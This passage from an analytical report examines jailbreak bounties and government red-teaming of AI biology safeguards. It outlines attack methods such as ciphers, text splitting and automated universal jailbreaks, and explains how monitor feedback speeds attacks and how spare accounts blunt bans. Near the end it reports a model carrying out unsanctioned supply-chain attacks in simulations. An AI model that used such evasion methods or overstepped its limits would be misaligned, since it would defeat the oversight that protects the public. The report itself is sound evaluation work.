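| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 | about 11% |
| Probe cascade | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | about 15% |

The last column comes from a one-sided exact test. For example, participants found 15 high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier and the separate classifiers combined, using 921,000 queries, 24.5% of which went to the exchange classifier. If both systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would independently have had a 24.5% chance of being found in the exchange classifier, and the chance of two or fewer being found there would be about 25%.

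Researchers conventionally require a probability below 5% before they rule out luck, and none of the three newer systems meets that standard. The probe cascade's rate is nearly four times lower than the separate classifiers', but two equally strong systems would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The campaign was too small for this gap to meet the standard. If it had run three times as long with the same discovery rate (3 in 594,000), the probability would have been about 2%.

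Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the chance of so few falls to about 4.5%. All three systems read the answer together with the prompt, and this is the paper's best statistical evidence that doing so helps. The evidence is still modest, because someone who pools the data after seeing the counts can choose a grouping that happens to pass the 5% significance threshold, and these campaigns didn't all follow the same rules.

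The evidence on universal jailbreaks is weaker still. Participants found four in the separate classifiers and none in the probe cascade, but they sent the probe cascade far fewer queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, participants would have found all four in the separate classifiers about 37% of the time.

These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because queries aren't independent. One person may send thousands while refining a single idea, and a good idea may lead to several related reports. In the extreme case, a campaign's result could depend on whether one or two unusually skilled people took part.

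There are good technical reasons to expect an exchange classifier to be harder to fool. The counts fit that expectation, since all three newer systems have lower rates than the old one, but they could not establish it on their own. They are better evidence that Anthropic greatly cut costs without a large loss of robustness, although the interval for the probe cascade includes rates higher than the 0.0187 measured for the separate classifiers.

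### What else changed between campaigns

More queries would have reduced the role of luck but not the effect of other differences between the campaigns. The most obvious difference is the guarded model, which changed from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the switch to Opus 4 matters much, because Sharma and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that classifiers contribute far more to robustness than refusal training does. But those experiments tested this on one older model, using prompts that people had written to get past classifiers. A more capable model might also be better at following a complicated disguised request while still giving a detailed answer, so the switch to Opus 4 could have made the exchange classifier look weaker than it was.

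The team also replaced four of the eight questions before testing the two-stage cascade. The questions in the 2024 bounty had varied widely in difficulty, so replacing half the list could noticeably raise or lower the discovery rate. Participants also received the old questions with their rubrics, which let them practise and showed them more clearly what a passing answer looked like. This probably made successful reports more likely.

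The new scheme paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. It also added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model would give, so participants had a reason, which they lacked in 2024, to aim for more than half. But an attack needs only six answers to count as a high-risk vulnerability, so lower pay for partial success may have led people to abandon or withhold attacks that would have counted under the old scheme. In that case, the discovery rate would fall even if the classifiers stayed the same.

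Participants no longer used up API credits either, because the team gave them a special version of the model that was free to query. Free queries encourage people to send more, and if they do so without having more ideas, the discovery rate falls.

Both the testers and Anthropic also learned from one campaign to the next. In May 2025, Anthropic opened a bounty on classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, starting with participants from the 2024 programme, and later that month moved its participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. The newer systems therefore probably faced more experienced attackers, which would make their low rates more impressive. But Anthropic can train on the attacks that participants send, according to its February 2026 risk report. A classifier trained on earlier attacks is better protected against those attacks and similar ones, which returning testers may be especially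 likely to try.

These changes affect the rate in different directions, and the published data aren't enough to separate their effects. Comparing only campaigns with the same rules helps somewhat. The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier were both tested under the original rules, so the main known difference besides the classifiers is the guarded model. The two-stage and probe cascades were both tested under the revised rules, with rates of 5 in 569,000 and 1 in 198,000. If their underlying rates were equal, a result at least this favorable to the probe cascade would still occur about 51% of the time, so the bounties provide essentially no evidence that it is more robust than the system it replaced.

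### Why 1,736 hours is not one quantity

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe cascade without finding an attack that answered all eight questions. A common rule of thumb, the rule of three, turns such a result into an upper bound. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). This drops to 5% when rT is about 3. With T = 1,736, the 95% upper bound on r is 3/1,736, or about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. (This too is a calculation from the paper's figures, not one that the paper makes.)

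The bound is loose. The null result for the probe cascade is compatible with a rate six times as high as in the public challenge, where participants who passed at least one question found one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. The same rule gives a bound of about one per 1,570 hours for the 4,720 hours of the 2024 bounty. The old prototype's bound is lower only because people spent longer attacking it.

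The rule also treats each hour as an independent trial with the same chance of success, which isn't how people find jailbreaks. The universal jailbreak in the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. If every universal jailbreak took that long, 17 people working 100 hours each might find several, while 1,736 people working one hour each would find none, however many existed. The total of 1,736 hours doesn't distinguish between these cases. Even if all 17 people failed, the 95% upper bound on each person's chance of success would still be about 16%.

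Cunningham and colleagues estimated the total hours from usage logs, as the 2024 team had done, but with five-minute blocks. A participant who sent a prompt, thought for half an hour and sent another would be counted as working for ten minutes. The discovery times are the finders' own estimates and may include all the time spent thinking, so dividing one figure by the other would mix two different measures of time. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's attacks at the UK AI Security Institute, also uses time as a measure but calls it "a pretty rough metric".

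The Kaplan–Meier estimator is a better tool for data in which many people give up before succeeding. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which concerns harmful assistance from AI agents, uses it to estimate how the chance of a first jailbreak grows with the number of strategies tried. At each step k, the estimator divides the number of first successes (d) by the number of cases that remain (n). The estimated chance that a system is still unbroken after s steps is the product of 1 − d/n over those steps.

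A bounty could use the same method with hours in place of strategies. Suppose ten people start, two quit after 10 hours, and one succeeds at 20. Eight people are still trying at 20 hours, so the estimated chance of getting that far without a success is 7/8. Three more quit at 30 hours, which leaves four, and one of those succeeds at 40. The estimated chance of reaching 40 hours without a success is then 7/8 × 3/4, or about 66%. Someone who keeps trying for 40 hours therefore has about a 34% chance of success, even though only two of the ten succeeded.

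The method assumes that those who quit would have done as well as those who stayed. People who are stuck probably quit sooner, in which case the 34% is too high. Still, such a curve would show whether the 1,736 hours were made up of many short visits or a few long efforts. Drawing one would require each participant's hours and results, which Cunningham and colleagues don't give.

### Universal jailbreaks from outside the bounty

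Cunningham and colleagues report that no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade at full detail. However, they add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the most important qualification to the comparison.

So the two-stage cascade was vulnerable to the kind of attack the bounty was meant to find, but 569,000 queries from bounty participants had not revealed one that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. The cascade's discovery rate of 0.0088 per thousand queries excludes the experts' successes. A company that relied on the bounty alone would not have known such an attack was possible. The footnote also matters for the probe cascade, for which the paper reports no universal jailbreak. The paper doesn't say whether the same experts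 attacked that system, and without a comparable attempt, the bounty's null result deserves much less weight.

The footnote doesn't give the experts' names, the hours they worked, the number of jailbreaks they found or the level of detail in the answers. The paper thanks UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions of the system, but doesn't credit any of them with these discoveries. Outside experts can have advantages that bounty participants lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what government testers received in earlier rounds, including unguarded models, details of the architecture and direct access to classifier scores. Testers can achieve far more in an hour with that information than by guessing from refusals.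 Few criminals would have it, so the experts' success is stronger evidence that universal jailbreaks exist than that an ordinary attacker would find one.

Automated tools are less likely to stay limited to experts. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to an October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company built an automated red-teaming system and gave it the same eight questions that bounty participants had faced between April and September, on three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs of question and classifier and tied in the other. It did so within 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months of bounty time.

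Anthropic had not yet published the details, and success on each pair separately doesn't mean that a single strategy worked on all eight questions. The company may have given its system knowledge that an outsider would lack. Even so, the comparison covers later classifiers than the four in the 2026 paper and suggests that the best human entry in a bounty can be much weaker than the best attack available.

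## Standing bug bounties on live products

A standing bug bounty stays open while customers use the product, so it can catch attacks that people invent after launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both run one for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information, and in 2026 Anthropic added a scheme for jailbreaks that help with hacking.

OpenAI began with separate bounties for individual models. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions. Two months later, the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set nearly the same task for GPT-5. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and covered only Codex Desktop, an app for OpenAI's coding assistant. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward.

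Anthropic's standing bug bounty programme targets the safeguards on its live models, whereas its 2024 bounty and the one it opened in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) tested safeguards it had not yet released. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, over a reported jailbreak led to the standing programme. Quartz (2026) covered the plan for the programme when the suspension ended, and Anthropic later confirmed that it had opened on HackerOne.

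| Date | Company | Model and product | Task | Top reward | Admission | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards | Universal jailbreak | $15,000 | By invitation, after application | Not stated |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased classifiers, then Claude Opus 4 | Universal jailbreak on CBRN subjects | $25,000 in the first phase | By invitation, after application | Not stated |
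| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | One prompt for ten biology and chemistry questions, from a clean chat | $25,000 | Vetted invitations and applications | Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) on prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5, no particular product named | The same, "without prompting moderation" | $25,000 | The same | The same |
| March 2026 (date of published terms) | Anthropic | Latest model and its live classifiers, through a special access route | Universal jailbreak on biological threats | $35,000 | Application | NDA, which also covers repaired flaws |
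| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | One prompt for five biology questions, from a clean chat without prompting moderation | $25,000 | Vetted invitations and applications | NDA, as in 2025 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that help with hacking | Not stated | Open to security researchers, no further terms stated | Not stated |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, plus GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Universal jailbreak on a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Rolling applications | NDA |

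### From a report to a repair

Researchers apply to Anthropic's standing programme through an online form. Accepted researchers sign an NDA, open an account with a HackerOne email address and receive a set of harmful biological questions. They then get free access to a version of Claude to attack, with the same model and classifiers as the company's most advanced live model. The HackerOne address presumably helps Anthropic distinguish participants from real attackers.

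Participants can submit a report at any time. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Scoring for accuracy should catch some of the padded answers that passed in the 2024 bounty. Anthropic alone decides what counts, and its public terms include no appeal procedure.

OpenAI has published less about its procedure. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and in 2025 they also had to submit a 150-word plan. They need an existing ChatGPT account, and those accepted join a dedicated reporting platform. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcements how it grades answers, so an outsider can't tell how detailed an answer must be.

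OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds a mitigation and tests again. Its example is a universal jailbreak that OpenAI found through its own automated search. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the cybersecurity tasks in CyberGym, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added mitigations. The zero applies only to that attack, and an attacker could still look for a variation that works.

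Jailbreaks are usually harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. A programmer can often find and correct faulty code, but a jailbreak exploits what a model or classifier has learned from many examples. The company may have to retrain it or lower a blocking threshold, which risks refusing more harmless requests. It also has to make sure the weakness doesn't return in the next model, so OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing on Astra.

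Jailbreaks are hard to fix, which may help explain why OpenAI excludes them from the public safety bounty it launched in March (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty pays for problems such as hidden instructions on a web page that hijack a user's AI agent. OpenAI may also reward flaws outside the listed categories, but only if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It directs people interested in jailbreaks to its private campaigns.

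### "From a clean chat without prompting moderation"

OpenAI's announcements don't define "clean chat", but it most naturally means a new conversation with no earlier messages. That would rule out attacks that steer the model gradually over a long exchange before asking for anything harmful. The same prompt also has to work on every question.

The words "without prompting moderation" were missing from the terms for ChatGPT agent and first appeared in those for GPT-5. They might mean only that no safeguard may block an answer, or, more strictly, that no monitor may flag the conversation. The difference matters because, even after the user has received the answer, OpenAI may respond to a flag by watching the account more closely, moving it to stricter blocking, restricting its access to biological capabilities or banning it.

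The stricter reading better fits the attacker OpenAI worries about most, someone who needs repeated help over a long period and can't risk losing the account. But it would also disqualify an attack that triggered a ban only after getting every answer, even though someone who needed only those answers would already have them.

A participant is unlikely to win the bounty by luck. On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of what it should have caught. If its misses were independent, the chance of it missing five harmful exchanges in a row would be about one in 2.6 million (0.052⁵). A universal jailbreak works because a disguise that gets past the monitor on one question is likely to get past it on the next, so the misses are not independent. The bounty therefore tests for a systematic blind spot, which a high average detection rate doesn't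 rule out.

Cutting the questions from ten to five made the task easier in one respect. An attack with an independent 80% chance of success on each question would pass all five about 33% of the time, roughly three times as often as it would pass all ten. But OpenAI also changed the product, the model and probably the questions, so the actual difference in difficulty between the two challenges may be much smaller.

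### What the companies have published

OpenAI announced four biology bounties without giving results for any of them, and it doesn't appear to have published any elsewhere. The missing results include how many people took part, how many valid reports they submitted, how much OpenAI paid, how long repairs took and whether anyone won.

Anthropic has published detailed counts for its research campaigns but nothing comparable for the standing programme. The closest thing is its October 2026 comparison of bounty submissions with an automated attacker, but Anthropic didn't say how well the submissions scored or how quickly it fixed the flaws they revealed.

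Changes in the terms are only weak evidence of how the bounty has gone. In April, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. In July it was still offering a reward for that model, but no longer limited it to the first success. Nobody may have won by then, or OpenAI may have decided to pay for more than one jailbreak. It may have raised the reward to attract more effort after a quiet few months, or because it had learned that jailbreaks were worth more than it had been paying.

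What readers can infer from a company's silence about a bounty depends on how often it would announce each outcome. Suppose it would announce 60% of bounties that ended without a break and 30% of those that ended with one. It would then stay silent about 40% of unbroken bounties and 70% of broken ones, so a reader who hears nothing should multiply the odds of a break by 1.75. If the company stays silent whatever happens, its silence is not evidence of either outcome. OpenAI seems closer to this case, because its NDAs cover all findings and communications and it has announced no results for any of its biology bounties.

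These bounties show that the companies have a channel for reports and are willing to pay for them, but a bounty is not evidence that the safeguards withstood it. Even a statement that nobody had won would be weak evidence without the number of people who tried and the hours they spent.

### Secrecy and safe harbour

The companies have a strong case for keeping successful prompts secret. If the inventor of a universal jailbreak publishes it before the company has fixed the flaw, people who could never have invented it can copy it and paste it into a chat. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks used for hacking, a technique gets the lowest score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

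The rest of a report can be dangerous too. A successful biology report may contain the harmful answers that the safeguards should have blocked. Details of the classifiers would help attackers plan, and publishing the questions would let a company or a participant prepare for only those questions. OpenAI shares some of its biological threat scenarios with selected outsiders but not with the public, because it considers the scenarios themselves potentially hazardous.

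Independent researchers object more to a company's permanent control over what they may publish than to a temporary delay. Participants in Anthropic's program need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. They also may not reveal details of the classifiers or models under test. In ordinary software security, researchers commonly give the vendor a fixed period, often about 90 days, before they publish a flaw. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, and publication lets others check whether the fix works. The AI companies' NDAs set no date after which a participant who thinks a fix is inadequate can warn others.

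Anthropic endorses the software industry's custom of responsible public disclosure, and its post on Fable 5's safeguards cites the security community's view that this helps defenders more than attackers. The comparison with jailbreaks is imperfect, because thousands of organisations may need to know about a software flaw to update their systems, whereas only Anthropic can repair Claude. But a technique that works on Claude may also work on another company's model, and that company can't defend against an attack it doesn't know about. This is a good argument for sharing reports among developers, but a weaker one for posting them online.

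A separate demand is for a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow agreed rules for good-faith testing. For AI products, it would also need to protect testers' accounts, because a researcher who probes a biology safeguard looks much like an attacker. Shayne Longpre and co-authors have argued for such protections in their work on how third parties should report AI flaws. Without these protections, people outside a private programme risk losing access to the product they study, and some may choose not to test it or not to report what they find.

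Anthropic's public terms authorise red-teaming through the special access route but contain no explicit promise of legal protection. The agreement that participants sign may include one, but it would not cover someone who comes across a jailbreak on an ordinary account.

The best argument against a broad safe harbour is that any attacker could claim to be a researcher after being caught. Account bans are one of the safeguards under test, and a promise not to ban anyone with a plausible story would weaken them. Vetting avoids this problem by establishing who the testers are before they start. A safe harbour could do something similar if it required researchers to register, stop once they had demonstrated the flaw, report it promptly and keep any harmful answers private.

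The danger of spreading attacks justifies keeping prompts, harmful answers and unfixed vulnerabilities secret, but not the number of participants, the number of valid reports or the time taken to fix problems. Anthropic's research papers have included participation and success counts without publishing working attacks, so the companies could publish similar figures for their standing bounties at little risk.

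### What the rewards encourage

A prize for the first success encourages speed but can discourage people from entering. One finder in Anthropic's campaigns reported that a universal jailbreak took 100 hours. Suppose ten equally skilled people each spend that long on OpenAI's challenge, with a 50% chance that one of them wins. Each person then has a 5% chance of winning, so a $25,000 prize is worth $1,250 to each on average, or $12.50 an hour. A $50,000 prize is worth $25 an hour, which is still low for a specialist with other work available.

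The reward for partial success is uncertain. In 2025, OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions using several different prompts. Its April 2026 terms listed no such prize, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards at its discretion. Two of the four winners of Anthropic's public challenge used several jailbreaks, and a similar success in Codex Desktop would not have guaranteed a reward. Researchers with a promising but incomplete attack may keep working on it rather than report it for an unknown sum, which delays the fix.

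OpenAI's bounty for conventional security flaws creates different incentives. It pays for medium, high and critical findings, so a researcher can earn something without finding a critical flaw. According to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the company raised its maximum payout in November 2026 to $172,000 including bonuses, more than three times the published reward for a universal jailbreak. High-quality reports and regular contributors earn extra. OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports awaiting payment and topped up awards from the previous 30 days, which gives researchers less reason to hold back a discovery in the hope of a higher payout.

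OpenAI reserves the $172,000 for exceptional cases and pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for ordinary critical flaws in ChatGPT. The best-paid security work therefore earns more than jailbreaking, but some serious software flaws earn no more than a jailbreak.

Vetting and NDAs also affect who takes part. They reduce the number of people who see dangerous material, and applicants with a record in biology or red-teaming may file better reports. But they keep out people who have no track record or won't identify themselves. They also deter researchers, including academics, who would gain more from publishing than from a chance at $50,000. If the remaining participants fail to break the safeguards, that is weaker evidence that the people left out would fail too.

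A narrow scope directs effort toward the harms that worry a company most, but offers no reward for finding other weaknesses. The April bounty paid nothing for a jailbreak that worked on GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT but not in Codex Desktop. OpenAI's public scheme covers ways of evading account bans, while its private programme covers biological jailbreaks. A serious attacker might need both, but neither scheme advertises a reward for showing that ban evasion and a jailbreak work together.

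People outside the bounty programmes can use a jailbreak themselves, sell it, or publish it for attention. No plausible bounty could be more attractive than all of these options. OpenAI plans against attacks such as a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems, and someone capable of that would not give up the jailbreak for $50,000. A person who wants to build a biological weapon may not be interested in money.

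A bounty can hinder attackers if honest participants find the same weaknesses first. Suppose a product has 20 universal jailbreaks and the company repairs five. An attacker who finds one at random has a 75% chance of finding one that still works. But if most people find the same few jailbreaks, and those are among the five repaired, the repairs could stop nearly all attackers.

Companies could estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered by comparing independent reports. If one group finds *a* jailbreaks, another finds *b*, and *m* are common to both, a simple estimate of the total is *ab/m*. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If one group finds six jailbreaks, the other finds five, and three are common to both, the estimated total is ten, of which the groups have found eight. The true total is probably higher, because both groups are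 more likely to find the easy jailbreaks. But the method only works if people report attacks that someone else has already found, and a bounty that pays only for the first success or for new techniques gives them little reason to do so.

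## Government institutes testing with inside access

Bounty participants attack a safeguard stack mostly from the outside. UK AISI and US CAISI look for the same kinds of weakness with far more help from the companies, which have given them unfinished safeguards, internal policies and detailed feedback on failed attempts. Most public information about this work dates from 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described the previous months' testing.

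### UK AISI and OpenAI, May to August 2025

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team combined red-teaming and biosecurity specialists, and its goal was to find universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave it:

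- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- helpful-only versions of its models
- internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the monitors' chain of thought, which is the reasoning that a monitoring model writes out before it reaches a verdict
- test configurations with selected safeguards switched off, including the system that bans accounts.

The monitors' reasoning is especially useful to an attacker because it shows why an attempt was blocked, whereas an ordinary user learns only that it failed. A tester who can read the reasoning can tell whether the monitor detected the disguised request or only flagged the subject as suspicious, and can change the attack accordingly.

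UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype, and OpenAI strengthened it after each round. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on particular results. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by re-engineering parts of its products (a few reports concerned configuration faults rather than jailbreaks), to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further.

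UK AISI found a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitors, partly by hand and partly with automated tools. OpenAI used this set to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement, but doesn't say whether it held any examples back for scoring. UK AISI's repeated attacks are more informative because the testers could adapt to each fix.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full moderation system "substantially strengthened" by the end. UK AISI could still break it, but universal attacks now required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many moderation flags. The added difficulty is more impressive because the testers had spent months learning how the system worked. But OpenAI gives no figures for hours, attempts or flags at the beginning or the end, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

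OpenAI concludes from the flags that its usage monitoring would probably catch anyone trying to develop such an attack and eventually lead to a ban. This is a prediction, since bans were off during the testing. The ChatGPT agent campaign offers some support, because human reviewers there banned every active tester whose traffic went through enforcement. However, the flags arose while UK AISI was developing its attacks. A finished attack that evades the moderation system may set off very few flags, so someone who gets it from its inventor, rather than developing it on the live product, could escape notice.

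### UK AISI, US CAISI and Anthropic

Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them unguarded models, classifier scores, internal safeguards reports, records of known vulnerabilities, and the specific requests its policies prohibit. It also supplied models with different levels of protection, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. The teams were in touch every day during critical phases.

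The government testers found several types of weakness. They could get a conversation past a classifier by planting misleading text in it. They could also hide a harmful request by using ciphers, substituting characters, or splitting harmful text into innocent-looking fragments. They also built an automated system that improved a mediocre jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one.

One finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. The testers developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's usual detection missed, and Anthropic decided that blocking this one attack would leave the underlying weakness in place. Anthropic doesn't identify the new architecture. The exchange classifier is the most likely candidate, because Anthropic designed it to catch disguised and split-up text and used it to guard Opus 4. If that is right, a government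 test contributed to the most important design change between the bounty campaigns.

Anthropic sees the two kinds of testing as complementary. Bounties bring in many varied reports from a large pool of people, while specialists with lasting access can find subtler attacks that depend on knowing the system well. The restructuring fits this view. However, Anthropic doesn't say which institute found what, or give the total number of jailbreaks the institutes found or hours they spent, so readers can't compare their discovery rate with the bounties'.

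### How access changes the meaning of a result

Detailed feedback on failed attempts can greatly shorten a search. Suppose a disguise works only if ten yes-or-no choices are all right. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed has 1,024 combinations to try and will need about 512 attempts on average. A tester who sees a score showing whether each change helped can settle the choices one at a time, in about 11 attempts.

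The difference matters more when failed attempts can lead to a ban. When red-teamers attacked GPT-5 through Gray Swan, a platform for such tests, OpenAI found that its safeguards blocked them every four messages on average. At that rate, the outsider in the example would be blocked about 128 times and the tester about three times. If each block carried a 1% chance of a ban (an invented figure), the outsider would have about a 28% chance of finishing on the first account, and the tester about 97%. But 128 blocks would bring only 1.3 bans on average, so an outsider with a few spare accounts could probably carry on. Bans therefore deter a persistent attacker only if the company bans quickly or can recognise people who return.

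The conditions of the 2025 tests helped the testers in different ways, and each affects what a successful attack means for people outside.

| Condition | How it helps testers | What a successful attack implies for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype safeguards | They can find faults before release | The attack matters only if the released version has the same fault |
| Unguarded or partly guarded models | They can build an attack in stages and check how much detail it loses | The attack is possible, but an outsider must develop it against the full stack and judge the answers alone |
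| Internal policies and design documents | They know what the safeguards look for | An outsider must work this out by trial and error, or obtain a leak |
| Monitor reasoning or classifier scores | They can see why an attempt failed, or how nearly it succeeded | An outsider would probably need many more attempts |
| Some layers switched off | They can locate the weak component | The product itself is not broken until the attack works with every layer on |
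| Account bans switched off | They can fail as often as they like | An outsider must succeed before a ban or keep replacing accounts |

If testers with all of these advantages fail to break the safeguards, that is strong but not conclusive evidence that the safeguards work. A small team can think of only a limited number of attacks, and Anthropic's public challenge showed that a larger and more varied group can find more.

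By contrast, when testers have no inside help and can be banned, their success shows that a real attacker could do the same. Their failure is weaker evidence, because they may only have run out of accounts or time, and a person with more of either might get through.

Some results fall between these cases. FAR.AI attacked GPT-5 through the API and found one general technique that got past some of the layers and would have yielded some information. OpenAI says that using it in practice would have triggered enforcement. Whether this counts as a failure of the stack depends on how quickly enforcement happens, which the test didn't measure.

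Companies could close part of this gap without slowing testers down. They could leave bans off, record every flag, and later apply the normal ban rules to the records to see when each account would have been banned. OpenAI did something similar with two days of traffic from its ChatGPT agent testers. If it published the same figure for UK AISI's attacks, outsiders could check its prediction about bans.

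### UK AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards

A few months before the OpenAI work began, UK AISI had set out how a company should evaluate its misuse safeguards. It published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* in February 2025, together with a template of questions for companies to answer. As the AI Security Institute summarises it, the process has five steps:

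1. The company states what its safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it makes.
2. It lists its safeguards. System safeguards keep users from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep dangerous people off the system altogether, and maintenance safeguards make sure the others go on working.
3. It gathers evidence from red-teaming, from tests on existing datasets and from automated attacks. Third parties should collect some of the evidence or assess what the company has collected.
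4. It plans regular reassessments, because people will develop new jailbreaks after release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes a justification. UK AISI suggests letting outsiders criticise the justification and publishing a version of it, with cuts if necessary.

The two collaborations did well on outside evidence because government experts attacked both individual components and whole systems. They also did well on reassessment, since both companies describe the work as continuing rather than tied to a single release.

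These tests did less to establish what counts as good enough. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI claims that its safeguards prevent users from causing severe harm by the routes in its threat model. This requirement is clear, but a red team can't test it directly. Neither company has published a pass mark for these tests, such as "no universal jailbreak within 200 hours of expert work", which would have given both sides a specific result to look for.

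The testing of OpenAI's safeguards also didn't cover account bans, because OpenAI had switched them off. A ban is an access safeguard in UK AISI's terms, since it keeps a person off the system. Anthropic doesn't say whether its government testers could lose their accounts.

The companies made the final decision themselves. Anthropic says the institutes challenged its assumptions and found places where its threat models needed more evidence, which is close to the outside criticism UK AISI recommends. OpenAI wrote an internal safeguards report for GPT-5 and published a summary without the details that might help attackers. But neither company has published a government judgement on whether the safeguards were good enough for release. UK AISI's statement that OpenAI's system was much stronger than before is only a comparison with an earlier system.

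After the principles, UK AISI published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* in May 2025, a worked argument for an imaginary company's product. In it, the red team must have at least the resources and opportunities that the company expects a novice attacker to have. The 2025 testers had far more than a novice would. Their extra help is harmless when the purpose is to find faults or to show that even a well-equipped attacker fails, but it is a problem for estimating how long a novice would need, because nobody knows how much it speeds up the work.

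### How independent are the tests?

Both institutes need a company's consent to test this way. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the collaborations voluntary and says the work depended on in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. A company can therefore influence a test by choosing what to provide.

The developer can also define what counts as a failure. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies". Help that those policies allowed would presumably not count as a failure, even if UK AISI thought it dangerous.

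The companies also wrote most of the public record. UK AISI's own post on the 2025 collaborations is a few paragraphs long, contains no findings, and refers readers to the companies' accounts for them. Of the 14 posts UK AISI lists by its red team between February 2025 and November 2026, only this one is about those collaborations.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* based its account of the findings on the companies' posts. It also included the opinion of an outside researcher, Md Raz of New York University, that commercial models are getting harder to jailbreak with each release.

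As a result, few figures are available. "More than a dozen" reports could come from a weak system or from very thorough testers, and readers can't tell which without knowing the number of attempts or the severity of each fault.

An institute that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. There is no public evidence that either institute concealed a serious problem, but the companies wrote most of the public record and would be unlikely to include such evidence. The governments also have their own interests. CyberScoop reported that some safety and security experts doubted whether Britain and the United States still prioritized AI safety while competing for the industry, and noted that both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has also made it the industry's main point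 of contact in the government, a role that may discourage it from criticizing companies publicly.

Other evidence counts in the institutes' favour. The companies did publish some embarrassing findings, including the jailbreak that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards. UK AISI also publishes critical results under its own name, though these tend to be methods or industry-wide findings. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) covered its Frontier AI Trends Report, which found that every system UK AISI had tested could be bypassed in some way and that protection varied between companies. Two months later, UK AISI described its automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks.

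In September 2026, UK AISI went further and named a product, reporting that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Although this result concerns the model's own behaviour rather than its resistance to misuse, it shows that UK AISI will publish unfavourable findings about a company whose cooperation it needs.

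### What changed during 2026

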